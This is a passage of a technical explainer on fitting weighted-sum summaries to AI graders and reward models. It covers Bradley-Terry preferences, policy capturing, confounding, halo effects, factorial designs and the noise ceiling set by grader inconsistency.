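# Summarising What AI Graders and Reward Models Weight: Weighted-Sum Approximations and Their Faithfulness

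## AI graders, reward models and the weighted-sum summary

An AI grader is an AI system that scores or ranks responses, usually those of another AI system. When there are too many responses for people to read, developers use graders to run benchmarks, pick the best of several drafts, or supply the reward signal in training. A grader returns a number or a choice, sometimes with a short explanation, but this output doesn't show how much each quality of the response counted.

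A weighted-sum summary is a common way to try to describe what an AI grader or reward model rewards. Someone rates a set of responses on named attributes, such as correctness, clarity and length, and then fits one weight per attribute so that the weighted total comes close to the grader's own scores. A small table can hold the weights, and readers can easily take them to mean more than the fitting procedure supports.

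### What graders put out

One of the two main kinds of grader is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains prompts that later work copied widely. One has the judge write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Another has it compare two answers and choose A, B or a tie. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the pairwise prompt, which lists six factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and instructs the judge to ignore length. The prompt doesn't assign weights to the six factors, so how depth trades off against accuracy, for example, depends on the model.

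A reward model learns from preferences to give each response a single number, the reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and add a linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. That layer is itself a weighted sum, but of unnamed internal activations, so it doesn't provide a list of attributes and weights. Developers use the reward to rank several candidate answers and keep the best, or to train another model.

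The training data for a reward model are mostly pairs of responses with a mark on the better one. Training on pairs needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 about 88 and a gap of 3 about 95. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

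The rule depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, and a reward of 4 means nothing without another to compare it with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rule's other assumptions, which are that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that each comparison is independent of the others. It notes that real preferences often break these assumptions. This matters for summaries as well as for training. If an LLM judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no formula that scores each response separately can match all three choices, whatever its weights.

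### Writing out the sum

For a grader that gives ratings, the weighted sum is

score ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is the response's rating on one attribute, each w is the weight on that attribute, and b is a constant. For a grader that chooses between two responses, the sum runs over differences and passes through the logistic function:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ),

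where each d is A's rating minus B's on one attribute. The second formula follows from the first by way of Bradley-Terry: subtract B's weighted sum from A's, and the constants cancel. A constant that survives in a pairwise fit therefore has another meaning. It measures a lean towards whichever response carries the label A.

Suppose a made-up grader has weights of 0.6 per point of correctness, 0.2 per point of clarity and 0.1 per hundred words, plus a constant of 1. Response A has correctness 8, clarity 6 and 200 words, so it scores 1 + 4.8 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 7.2. Response B has correctness 7, clarity 8 and 500 words, so it scores 1 + 4.2 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 7.3. One point of correctness is worth three points of clarity or 600 words of extra length, so B's two extra points of clarity and 300 extra words together slightly outweigh its one-point deficit in correctness. If the same grader made pairwise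 choices with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 and no lean to either side, the weighted sum of the differences between A and B would be 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.2, and A would win about 45 per cent of the time. The pairwise weights are twice the size of the rating weights because they are in different units, but the ratios between them are the same.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, fitted a sum of the first kind to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They prompted the model to rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely a freelancer was to be hired for a project. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and badly mismatched skills by 0.7. The sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the scores. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted the pairwise form to 21 LLM judges, using 87 attributes.

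In both studies, the sum describes a grader that already existed. Other sums are part of the scoring from the start. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models help to design language teaching. Each task has pass/fail criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and an LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total of all the positive points available. With criteria worth 10, 6 and −4, a response that meets the first and commits the fault in the third gets (10 − 4) / 16, or 0.375. The benchmark's designers chose these weights, so nobody has to estimate them, but how the LLM judge reaches each pass or fail is still unclear. Some reward models also have built-in attribute weights. Tables of built-in and fitted weights can look identical, so readers need to know which kind they are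 reading.

### The human precedent

Psychologists worked out both this method and its main limitation decades ago by studying human judges. Some of this work began at the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas. Joe Ward, who worked there, described the problem in recollections that appear in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). To best assign recruits to jobs, the Air Force needed to know the value of each person in each job, and nobody did. But counsellors were already placing recruits, presumably with some idea of value in mind. Ward and his colleagues thought they could fit regression equations to the counsellors' judgments and use the predictions as the missing values.

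*Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes* describes policy capturing as a method in which the researcher presents a series of cases to a decision maker, collects a number for each, and derives the regression equation that best predicts those numbers. The same work distinguishes this from explicit weighting, which is the counterpart of a rubric with fixed points. Tom Stewart, a judgment researcher, objected to the name "policy capturing" because he concluded that researchers in the field don't capture anything.

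The psychologist Paul Hoffman (not the Hoffmann of the hiring study) gave the best statement of the worry behind that joke before the term existed. He was interested in how clinicians combine test scores and symptoms into a diagnosis. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) proposed describing a clinician's judgment as "a simple weighted sum" of the available information. He considered the description adequate if it predicted the judgments well, but insisted that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. To prove this, he supposed that J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two pieces of information. Then J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well as long as X + Y is not negative, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The two formulas describe different procedures, but since their predictions are identical, we cannot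 tell from the ratings which one the judge used.

Hoffman took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Similarly, a paramorphic model of a judge is correct at one level of description but does not describe the level below.

His data included a case in point. One psychologist gave a long account of how he judged sociability from patterns in a personality profile, with some scores counting only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman built a model to match that account. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, and a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Perhaps the man was simpler than he believed, or perhaps the sum imitated a complicated process well enough to hide it. The correlations cannot settle which,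 and Hoffman warned against resting much on a single person. Nor did the weighted sum always win: *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' diagnoses and found that several non-linear models fitted them better than the linear one. (A separate line of work, which includes *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, asks whether sums with unfitted weights, such as equal ones, can beat clinicians at predicting outcomes.)

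### Three claims from one table of weights

A weighted-sum summary of a grader can be used to make any of three claims, and the table of weights can be the same for each.

The prediction claim is that the sum reproduces the grader's scores or choices on responses not used in the fitting. Errors on new responses would refute it if they were larger than the grader's own inconsistency can explain. Hoffman measured this inconsistency by having two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores, then rate them all again several days later. The weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with the other's. After he corrected for each judge's inconsistency, the sum predicted the first judge almost perfectly but still missed 17.7 per cent of the variance in the second judge's ratings, so the claim is only roughly true for the second judge.

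The effect claim is that intervening to raise one attribute by one unit, with the others held fixed, changes the score by that attribute's weight. Users of regression easily slip into this reading. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* defends the raw regression weight as the best index of importance on the grounds that it gives the expected change in the overall rating per unit change in a cue. The direct way to refute the effect claim is to change only one attribute of a response and find that the score changes by an amount other than the weight, or by different amounts depending on the rest of the response.

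Good prediction doesn't establish the effect claim, because attributes can be correlated. If the longer responses in a dataset also tend to be more accurate, a weighted sum can give weight to length and predict well even though padding an answer wouldn't raise its score. In Hoffman's example, one cue correlates at 0.4 with the judgment, a second cue is uncorrelated with the judgment, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. Regression then gives the second cue a weight of −0.566, even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by generating every combination of their chosen attributes, 10,800 invented profiles against 16 project briefs. This made the attributes uncorrelated, so they could read each weight as an average causal effect. The effects still varied between profiles. The penalty for inexperience, for instance, was about 0.07 points smaller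 when the freelancer had an Arabic-sounding name.

The effect claim can also hold when the prediction claim fails. A summary might give the right effect for every attribute it lists and still predict badly because it leaves out something important.

The computation claim is the strongest: the grader arrives at its score by estimating each attribute and adding up the estimates with these weights. If that were true, and the attribute ratings measured the same quantities that the grader estimates, the sum would predict the scores and the weights would give the effects. A clear failure on either count is therefore evidence against the claim. Success on both would not establish it, for the reason Hoffman gave; that requires evidence from inside the model. A researcher might find the internal state that tracks correctness, alter it, and check whether the score changes as the weight implies. If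 the score didn't change, that would be evidence against the claim. People who can access a grader only through a company's interface cannot run this test.

Hoffman's point has a counterpart in machine learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the "Rashomon effect", in which many models perform a prediction task about equally well while relying on different features. Two teams could therefore fit weighted sums to the same grader, reach the same accuracy, and publish different weights.

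The word "faithful" tends to obscure the difference between these claims. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper about image classifiers, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) define a faithful explanation as one that reflects a model's internal computation, but they measure faithfulness by how closely a surrogate, a simple stand-in model that works from the explanation, reproduces the original's outputs. Their surrogate starts from the network's own activations, so it is closer to the internal computation than a sum over outside ratings could be, but matching outputs is still a test of prediction. They have a good reason for keeping the surrogate simple: it represents the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the output, and a complicated surrogate would leave the reader as puzzled as before. That is also most of the reason to prefer a weighted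 sum to a summary that fits better. The groups studying AI graders have mostly been careful about what they claim. Cao and colleagues write that their weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, and Hoffmann and colleagues say only that the model behaves "as if" it applied a weighted sum.

### Who wants these summaries

How much this matters depends on the decision being made. The hiring study is an audit by researchers at Malt, a freelance marketplace, who chose Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because the platform they studied already used it. An auditor who wants to know whether a woman's name lowers a score needs a weighted sum that captures the name's effect, not just one that predicts scores well. On average, the names made almost no difference to the ratings. Socio-demographic details had more influence when the researchers asked the model to rank profiles side by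 side, which suggests that the findings of an audit of a grader's ratings may not apply to its choices.

People who run benchmarks want to compare graders before they pick one. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, puts more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B puts more weight on empathy than on correctness. Each judge's weights were similar when the researchers fitted them on different halves of the data, so the differences between judges are stable. Stable differences in behaviour may be enough for choosing between two judges, as long as the responses to be graded resemble the ones in the study.

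Correcting a judge's verdicts can require less knowledge of how the judge works than auditing it does. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons, discarded its overall verdict, and computed a new one using weights fitted to reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on new data rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The new weighted sum only has to predict the labels, so it doesn't matter how the judge reached its original verdicts. A developer who trains a model against a reward model needs to know more than an audit requires. Training changes responses in whatever direction raises the reward, so the developer needs to know how each change affects the reward, even when it takes responses well outside the set used to fit the weights.

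## Choosing the attributes and the test cases

A regression can estimate weights only for the attributes the analyst includes, and only if those attributes vary across the responses. If the analyst leaves out formatting, or collects only well-formatted responses, the regression will show nothing about how the grader treats formatting, even if the weighted sum predicts the grader's scores well.

### Where the attributes come from

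The quickest source of attributes is the grader's own rubric. The MT-Bench pairwise prompt, for example, lists six, from helpfulness to level of detail, and using them lets an analyst compare the fitted weights with the instructions. But a rubric lists what its writer wanted the judge to consider, so it usually omits the attributes an audit most needs to test for, such as the use of bullet points. Rubric criteria can also overlap (depth and level of detail are hard to tell apart), and a reward model has no rubric.

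Researchers can instead write a long inventory. Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes in 14 families, including many that few rubrics would mention, such as moralizing tendency, hedging and sycophancy. Their prompts asked which response had more of a characteristic, without asking which was better. That wording is worth copying because a question about merit could let the overall verdict influence the attribute ratings. A long list is less likely to miss something important, but it brings in near-duplicates. Theirs includes elaboration, detail level, depth and explanatory depth, as well as both conciseness and verbosity. A regression can shift weight between near-duplicates with almost no change in its predictions, so their individual weights mean little. In tests on four judges, the six attributes with the largest weights gave 70 to 87 per cent of the improvement that all 87 gave in matching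 reference labels, but the researchers had to fit all 87 to find those six.

Researchers can discover attributes from data without listing them in advance. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model is prompted to read preference pairs and propose principles that might explain the choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more statistical method with three steps.

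The first step finds how paired responses differ, without using the preference labels. The researchers turned each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted B's embedding from A's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network reconstructs each difference from a few "features" in a fixed set of 32, with about four active for any pair. A feature is positive when A has more of something, negative when B has more, and zero when it doesn't apply. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which doesn't allow negative values, tended to learn each concept twice, once for A and once for B.

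The second step puts the features into words. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs with very high values and described what distinguished the two responses. The researchers repeated this with five different samples to get five candidate descriptions. To test each description, they had a smaller model read 300 other pairs and mark which response fitted it better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's "fidelity". They kept the best description of each feature, and dropped the feature if that description's correlation wasn't statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remained. Mean fidelity was only 0.33, which leaves about nine-tenths of a feature's variation unexplained by its description (although the marks have only three possible values, which also lowers the correlation). A feature's weight is therefore not quite the weight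 of the attribute its description names. One remedy is to replace the feature values with a model's ratings of the responses against the descriptions, as Movva and colleagues did when they compared datasets.

The third step brings in the choices. For each feature separately, the researchers fitted

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β and γ are the fitted coefficients. They reported the result as a change in win rate at equal length. These are effects for one feature at a time, whereas a weighted sum needs all of them in the same regression. When the researchers put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 stayed significant.

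The datasets contained feedback used to train or evaluate language models, so the summaries describe the people who gave that feedback. The procedure doesn't require human choices, though, and an analyst could replace the labels with an LLM judge's choices or a reward model's rankings.

The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen win for A above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5. The features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing when this share was calculated for each dataset and then averaged. The share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A summary built from these features would therefore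 be nearly as good as the reward model on LMArena, but would miss most of what predicts choices on HH-RLHF.

Some of the findings would have been hard to guess. On LMArena, a refusal lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and in the strongest examples the refusals were correct and the winning answers were unsafe. The researchers flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25, with no measurable loss elsewhere, so these were evidently the right pairs to flip. Annotators' written reasons for 5,000 choices in one dataset also gave the features some support. Of these reasons, 60.4 per cent matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

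In a comparison on five datasets, 43 of the top 50 features from the method of Movva and colleagues significantly predicted preferences, against 28 of 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, whose principles were broader and missed the votes against refusals. The method did worse in a later comparison. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that it scored 0.21 for semantic coherence and predicted preferences with 60.43 per cent accuracy, against 0.38 and 83.78 per cent for the paper's own reward model, which is divided into 20 specialised "experts". But at least some of those experts correspond to kinds of prompt, such as requests for advice on personal or professional challenges, so they don't form a list of response attributes.

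Discovery based on text embeddings will probably miss correctness, which most people would want to check first. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. It makes sense to start with the rubric, add correctness, length and formatting if they are missing, and use discovery to look for attributes nobody thought of.

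### Who rates the attributes

The grader can rate the attributes itself. This is useful because the ratings then reflect correctness or clarity as the grader judges them, including its mistakes. But its overall verdict may also influence the ratings, which is the halo effect discussed below.

Another model can supply a single set of attribute ratings for all the graders under study. Cao and colleagues fitted weights using each judge's own ratings and, separately, using a shared set. Both versions predicted the judges' choices with an accuracy of about 0.82. If the judges' verdicts had strongly influenced their own ratings, those ratings should have predicted the choices better, unless the shared ratings were also more precise.

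A second model is not much of a check on the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave 5,003 rubric questions to several LLM judges and to two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. They looked at the questions that one decision model, Jev, got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges repeated its answer 96.0 per cent of the time, where independent errors would have given 50.3 per cent. Two models that agree on a rating may simply share a mistake. (Decision models do make long inventories affordable: the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.)

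Models and people agree best on attributes that someone can check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from five LLM judges and three people on the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. For task quality, which covers constraints that a rater can verify, the correlation between a judge and a person averaged 0.418, close to the 0.474 between two people. For linguistic acceptability it was 0.207, against 0.357 between people. The judges agreed with one another on acceptability about as well as the people did, at 0.356, so they seem to share an idea of acceptability that differs from the human one. Readers will assume an attribute's name means what people usually mean by it, so people should rate at least a sample of responses for subjective attributes. More than one person should rate each response, because the correlation between two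 people can be as low as 0.357.

A program should measure any attribute that can be counted. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, had a language model score qualities such as expertise from 1 to 5, but computed word count and readability directly and rescaled them to the same range. A word count is the same on every run and doesn't depend on how good the answer seems.

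Bang and colleagues also warn that language models' ratings cluster in the middle of the scale and distort regression weights. Part of the distortion is a change of units. If a model uses only 5 to 8 where people would use 1 to 10, a weight of 0.6 per human point becomes 1.8 per model point, even though the grader hasn't changed. Lost information is a more serious problem. When most responses get a 3 for clarity, rounding hides real differences, so clarity's weight shrinks towards zero and correlated attributes gain weight. A consistently harsh rater is less of a problem, because the constant in the sum absorbs a fixed offset.

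Their own solution is to weight each criterion by how differently its scores are distributed in known good and known bad texts. This avoids regression, but it weights each criterion separately, so two criteria that measure the same thing both get full weight. These weights therefore can't replace weights that are meant to measure an attribute's effect with the other attributes held fixed.

### Halo effects, and rating together or one at a time

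A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. In a weighted-sum summary, it can give weight to an attribute that has no effect on the grader's scores. Suppose a grader scores responses on correctness alone, but gives higher clarity ratings to the responses it has scored highly. Real correctness ratings contain errors, so the clarity ratings act as a second measure of correctness and get a positive weight in the regression. If the correctness ratings were perfect, clarity would add no information and its weight would be zero. The sum may predict the scores very well, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

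The score patterns of LLM judges are consistent with a halo effect. Mukherjee and colleagues had 14 judges rate health answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, then counted how many independent directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in each judge's ratings. The count could range from one, if all four ratings rose and fell together, to four, if they moved separately. It was three or fewer for 11 of the 14 judges and four for the human ratings. The study doesn't call this a halo effect, and random error in the human ratings could also explain the gap, because it would spread those ratings over more directions.

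The usual precaution is to ask about one attribute per prompt, so that the model's other ratings aren't in the prompt when it rates each one. Rao and Callison-Burch made this their main procedure for that reason, and also ran the same LLM judges on whole rubrics at once. Accuracy changed somewhat, but the main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same in both modes. This supports using whole rubrics to score responses, but it is little evidence that they are suitable for fitting weights. There the problem is how strongly a judge's ratings correlate with one another, and a judge can be equally accurate in both modes with quite different correlations. Separate prompts also can't remove a halo that comes from reading the response itself. An analyst can rate a few hundred responses both ways and compare the correlations between attributes. If they are much higher in the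 joint ratings, separate prompts are worth the money.

Cao and colleagues went furthest, asking about each attribute in a separate call and then repeating the call with the two responses swapped. This took 182.7 million calls for 50,013 pairs and 21 judges. They counted a rating only if it pointed to the same response both times. Two small models chose the second response about 80 per cent of the time and gave usable ratings in only 11 and 17 per cent of cases. The other 19 ranged from 27 to 64 per cent. The rule removes a lot of noise, but the ratings it keeps come from the clearer differences. Anyone who treats a missing direction as a tie should say so, because "no difference" and "no stable answer" are different findings. For the same reason, analysts should avoid Bang and colleagues' fallback of scoring failed calls as a neutral 3, which adds invented ratings to the middle of the scale.

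### Natural cases and factorial cases

Natural cases are responses that models have produced, and their attributes tend to rise and fall together. A factorial design contains every combination of the chosen attributes, so each one varies independently of the rest.

The table below shows the difference for a made-up grader that starts at 4, then adds 3 points if the response is correct and 1 point if it is long. The last two columns give the number of responses of each kind in two sets of 100.

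| Response | Grader's score | Natural set | Factorial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 4 | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong, long | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Correct, short | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Correct, long | 8 | 40 | 25 |

In the natural set, long responses average 7.4 and short ones 4.6, so length appears to be worth 2.8 points. In the factorial set, the averages are 6.5 and 5.5, and the difference is the true effect of 1 point. Half of the long responses and half of the short ones in this set are correct, so correctness cancels out of the comparison.

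A regression on both attributes would still recover the 3 and the 1 from the natural set, because 20 responses are either long and wrong or short and correct, which lets it separate the two effects. The correlation between the attributes here is 0.6, so the uncertainty in each weight is 1.25 times as large as in the factorial set, given the same amount of noise in the scores. With only four such responses, the correlation would be 0.92 and the uncertainty about 2.5 times as large as in the factorial set. With none, the regression could estimate that correctness and length are worth 4 points together, but not how to split those points between them.

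An attribute may also vary little or not at all in a natural set. Movva and colleagues found this when they compared two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment's developers prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues. No fitting method could get a reliable weight for an attribute that hardly varies, so each attribute's spread is worth checking before paying for grading.

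In their factorial hiring study, Hoffmann and colleagues based the attribute values, such as 1, 5 or 9 years of experience and five daily rates, on real freelancers' profiles. Some combinations were impossible. A freelancer with no completed projects can't have a client rating or a badge, so the researchers merged all three signals into one reputation attribute with five levels. They also left out Arabic female names, which were very rare among the platform's developers. The design therefore can't fully separate the effect of a badge from that of a track record, or estimate the effect of gender among Arabic names.

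Profiles suit this treatment because they consist of separate fields. Prose is harder because a writer can't make an answer more detailed without making it longer or cutting something else, and an answer that is confidently argued, very well organised and wrong may be unlike anything the grader normally receives. Testing every combination also takes too many versions of each response: 1,024 for ten attributes with two levels each, and about 10²⁶ for 87. Researchers can instead test a random sample of the combinations, which keeps the attributes nearly uncorrelated, or edit one attribute at a time in a natural response.

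Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles don't represent the real market, since they aimed to isolate effects. Using unrepresentative cases changes the weights whenever an attribute's effect depends on the other attributes. Suppose length added 2 points to correct answers and none to wrong ones. The factorial set, where half the answers are correct, would give length an average effect of 1 point. If 90 per cent of the answers in use are correct, the average effect there is 1.8 points. The factorial design is better for auditing whether a grader responds to a name or a formatting trick, but natural cases, preferably drawn from the same source as the responses to be scored, are better for predicting next month's scores.

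### What an omitted attribute does to the rest

If an analyst fits length to the natural set in the table and leaves correctness out, the weight on length comes out at 2.8. The general rule for a sum fitted to ratings is

fitted weight = own effect + (effect of the omitted attribute × how much it rises with the included one).

In the natural set, 80 per cent of long responses and 20 per cent of short ones are correct, a difference of 0.6, so omitting correctness gives length a fitted weight of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. If the grader instead deducted a point for length, the fitted weight would be −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and the penalty would look like a bonus. In the factorial set the difference is zero, so the weight on length stays at 1 even when correctness is omitted.

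With pairwise choices, even a factorial design doesn't fully protect the weights from the effect of omitted attributes. Suppose a length advantage adds 1 in the logistic formula, and correctness, which the regression omits, adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The longer response then wins about 98 per cent of the time when correctness favours it and 12 per cent when it doesn't, or 55 per cent overall. A regression on length alone would give length a weight of about 0.2 instead of 1. The grader's response to length hasn't changed, but the weight is smaller because large differences in correctness decide most of the choices and the regression treats them as randomness. Pairwise weights from studies with different attribute lists are therefore not comparable in size, even for the same grader.

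This problem occurs with features discovered in real data. When Movva and colleagues left out the control for word count, features resembling length emerged as preferences. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, people who asked for help with formal outfits or building a website got answers about eco-friendly choices. The annotators were probably rejecting these answers as irrelevant, but the regression didn't include relevance. In LMArena, responses that avoided sexual content lost votes. This could have been only because many of them were refusals, but the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusal and when they removed pairs containing a refusal.

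Adding an attribute also changes what the other weights mean. If the sum includes length, the weight on detail measures the value of extra detail at the same length. An analyst who wants the total effect of making answers more detailed, including the effect of the extra words, should leave length out. Both choices are valid, but readers need to know which one the analyst made.

### What to record before fitting

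Most of these decisions are invisible in the finished table of weights, and some are hard to reconstruct later. An analyst should write down the following before fitting anything:

- the grader's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether it gives ratings or choices;
- the definition of each attribute, where it came from and which direction counts as more;
- the attributes considered and dropped, and any known influence with no rating, such as correctness or length;
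- who or what rated each attribute, with which prompt, and whether together or one at a time;
- whether the rater could see the grader's verdict;
- the share of ratings that failed, tied or reversed when the responses changed places, and how the analysis will treat them;
- the source of the cases, every filter applied to them, and any combinations that are missing or impossible;
- the spread of each attribute and the correlation between each pair;
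- which cases to keep back for testing, chosen so that no prompt appears on both sides of the split.

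## Measuring how consistent the grader is

An LLM judge may give the same response 6 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next. A weighted sum predicts a single score for that response, so it will be wrong on at least one of the two runs, however well the analyst chose the attributes. Unless the analyst knows how much the scores vary between runs, they can't tell whether a poor fit comes from a bad summary or an inconsistent grader, so it makes sense to measure consistency before fitting any weights.

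### The noise ceiling

Suppose a grader scores each response several times under identical conditions. Each score is

S = T + E,

where T is the average the response would get over a very large number of runs, and E is the deviation on one run. If the deviations average zero for every response and are independent between runs, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(E).

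The reliability, ρ = Var(T) / Var(S), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between responses. It is also the correlation between two runs over the same responses, because the runs have only T in common, so an analyst can estimate it by scoring every response twice.

Now take any summary that predicts a score f from the response. On a run that played no part in the fitting, its average squared error is

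average of (S − f)² = average of (T − f)² + Var(E),

since the deviation on a new run is unrelated to both T and f. R-squared, the share of variance a model accounts for, is 1 minus this error divided by Var(S). A perfect summary would have f = T and still be left with the error Var(E), so

R² ≤ 1 − Var(E) / Var(S) = ρ.

This is the noise ceiling. It equals the correlation between runs, not the square of that correlation, which is an easy slip to make.

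If single scores have a reliability (ρ) of 0.60, no summary can have an R-squared above 0.60 on new scores. Since R² = ρ × (the share of Var(T) that the sum captures), a weighted sum with an R-squared of 0.54 captures 0.54 / 0.60, or 90 per cent, of what is predictable. Someone who saw only the 0.54 would think the sum missed nearly half of the grader's behaviour.

Averaging K runs divides the noise variance by K and raises the ceiling to

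Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.60, averaging three runs gives a reliability of 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82, and averaging ten gives about 0.94. The R-squared of the same weighted sum would rise from 0.54 to about 0.74 against three-run averages. An R-squared is hard to interpret unless the analyst also gives the number of runs behind each score. Averaging runs in the analysis also doesn't reduce the noise in the scores of people who use the grader once per response.

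The ceiling depends on the responses as well as the grader. If the noise variance is 1.0 and the stable variance 1.5, the reliability is 0.60. On a more varied set with a stable variance of 4.0, the same grader has a reliability of 0.80. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect on KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank responses. In simulations of a judge that got 4.72 per cent of checklist items wrong, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses varied. Analysts should therefore measure reliability on the same kind of responses they will use to test the fit, and report the spread of scores alongside the reliability.

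Pairwise choices need a different calculation. If a grader chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is always A, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Two runs on that pair agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If every pair were like this, the ceiling on accuracy would be 80 per cent. But a grader that always made the same choice on 36 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest would also agree with itself 68 per cent of the time, and its ceiling would be 68 per cent. Repeat agreement of 68 per cent therefore only shows that the ceiling is between 68 and 80 per cent, and narrowing that range takes more than two runs per pair.

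Reward models normally have a ceiling close to 1, because they compute their scores without random sampling. If a sum fits a reward model badly, the problem is in the summary, which may be missing an attribute, use poor attribute ratings or assume a straight-line relationship where there isn't one. LLM judges generate text, usually with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Temperature 0 is meant to remove the randomness, but repeated runs can still differ. In one 2026 experiment on rating scales, described below, the share of identical scores on two runs at temperature 0 ranged from 64 to 98 per cent.

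### Order of presentation

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the social sciences' standard distinction between random and systematic errors to LLM judges. Random errors make repeated measurements disagree, which lowers reliability. Systematic errors push measurements in a particular direction, which lowers validity, or how well scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure.

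A systematic error is still part of the grader's behaviour, so a summary can predict it if the analyst records its cause. For example, the constant in the pairwise sum can capture a judge's preference for whichever response comes first. But if the analyst shuffles the order without recording it, that preference looks like noise and makes the fit worse.

Repeats in a fixed order can't detect this problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off. They measured both repeat reliability and position bias for 16 of the judges. They repeated each comparison three to five times and disabled caching so that no repeat could return a stored answer. Average repeat reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect.

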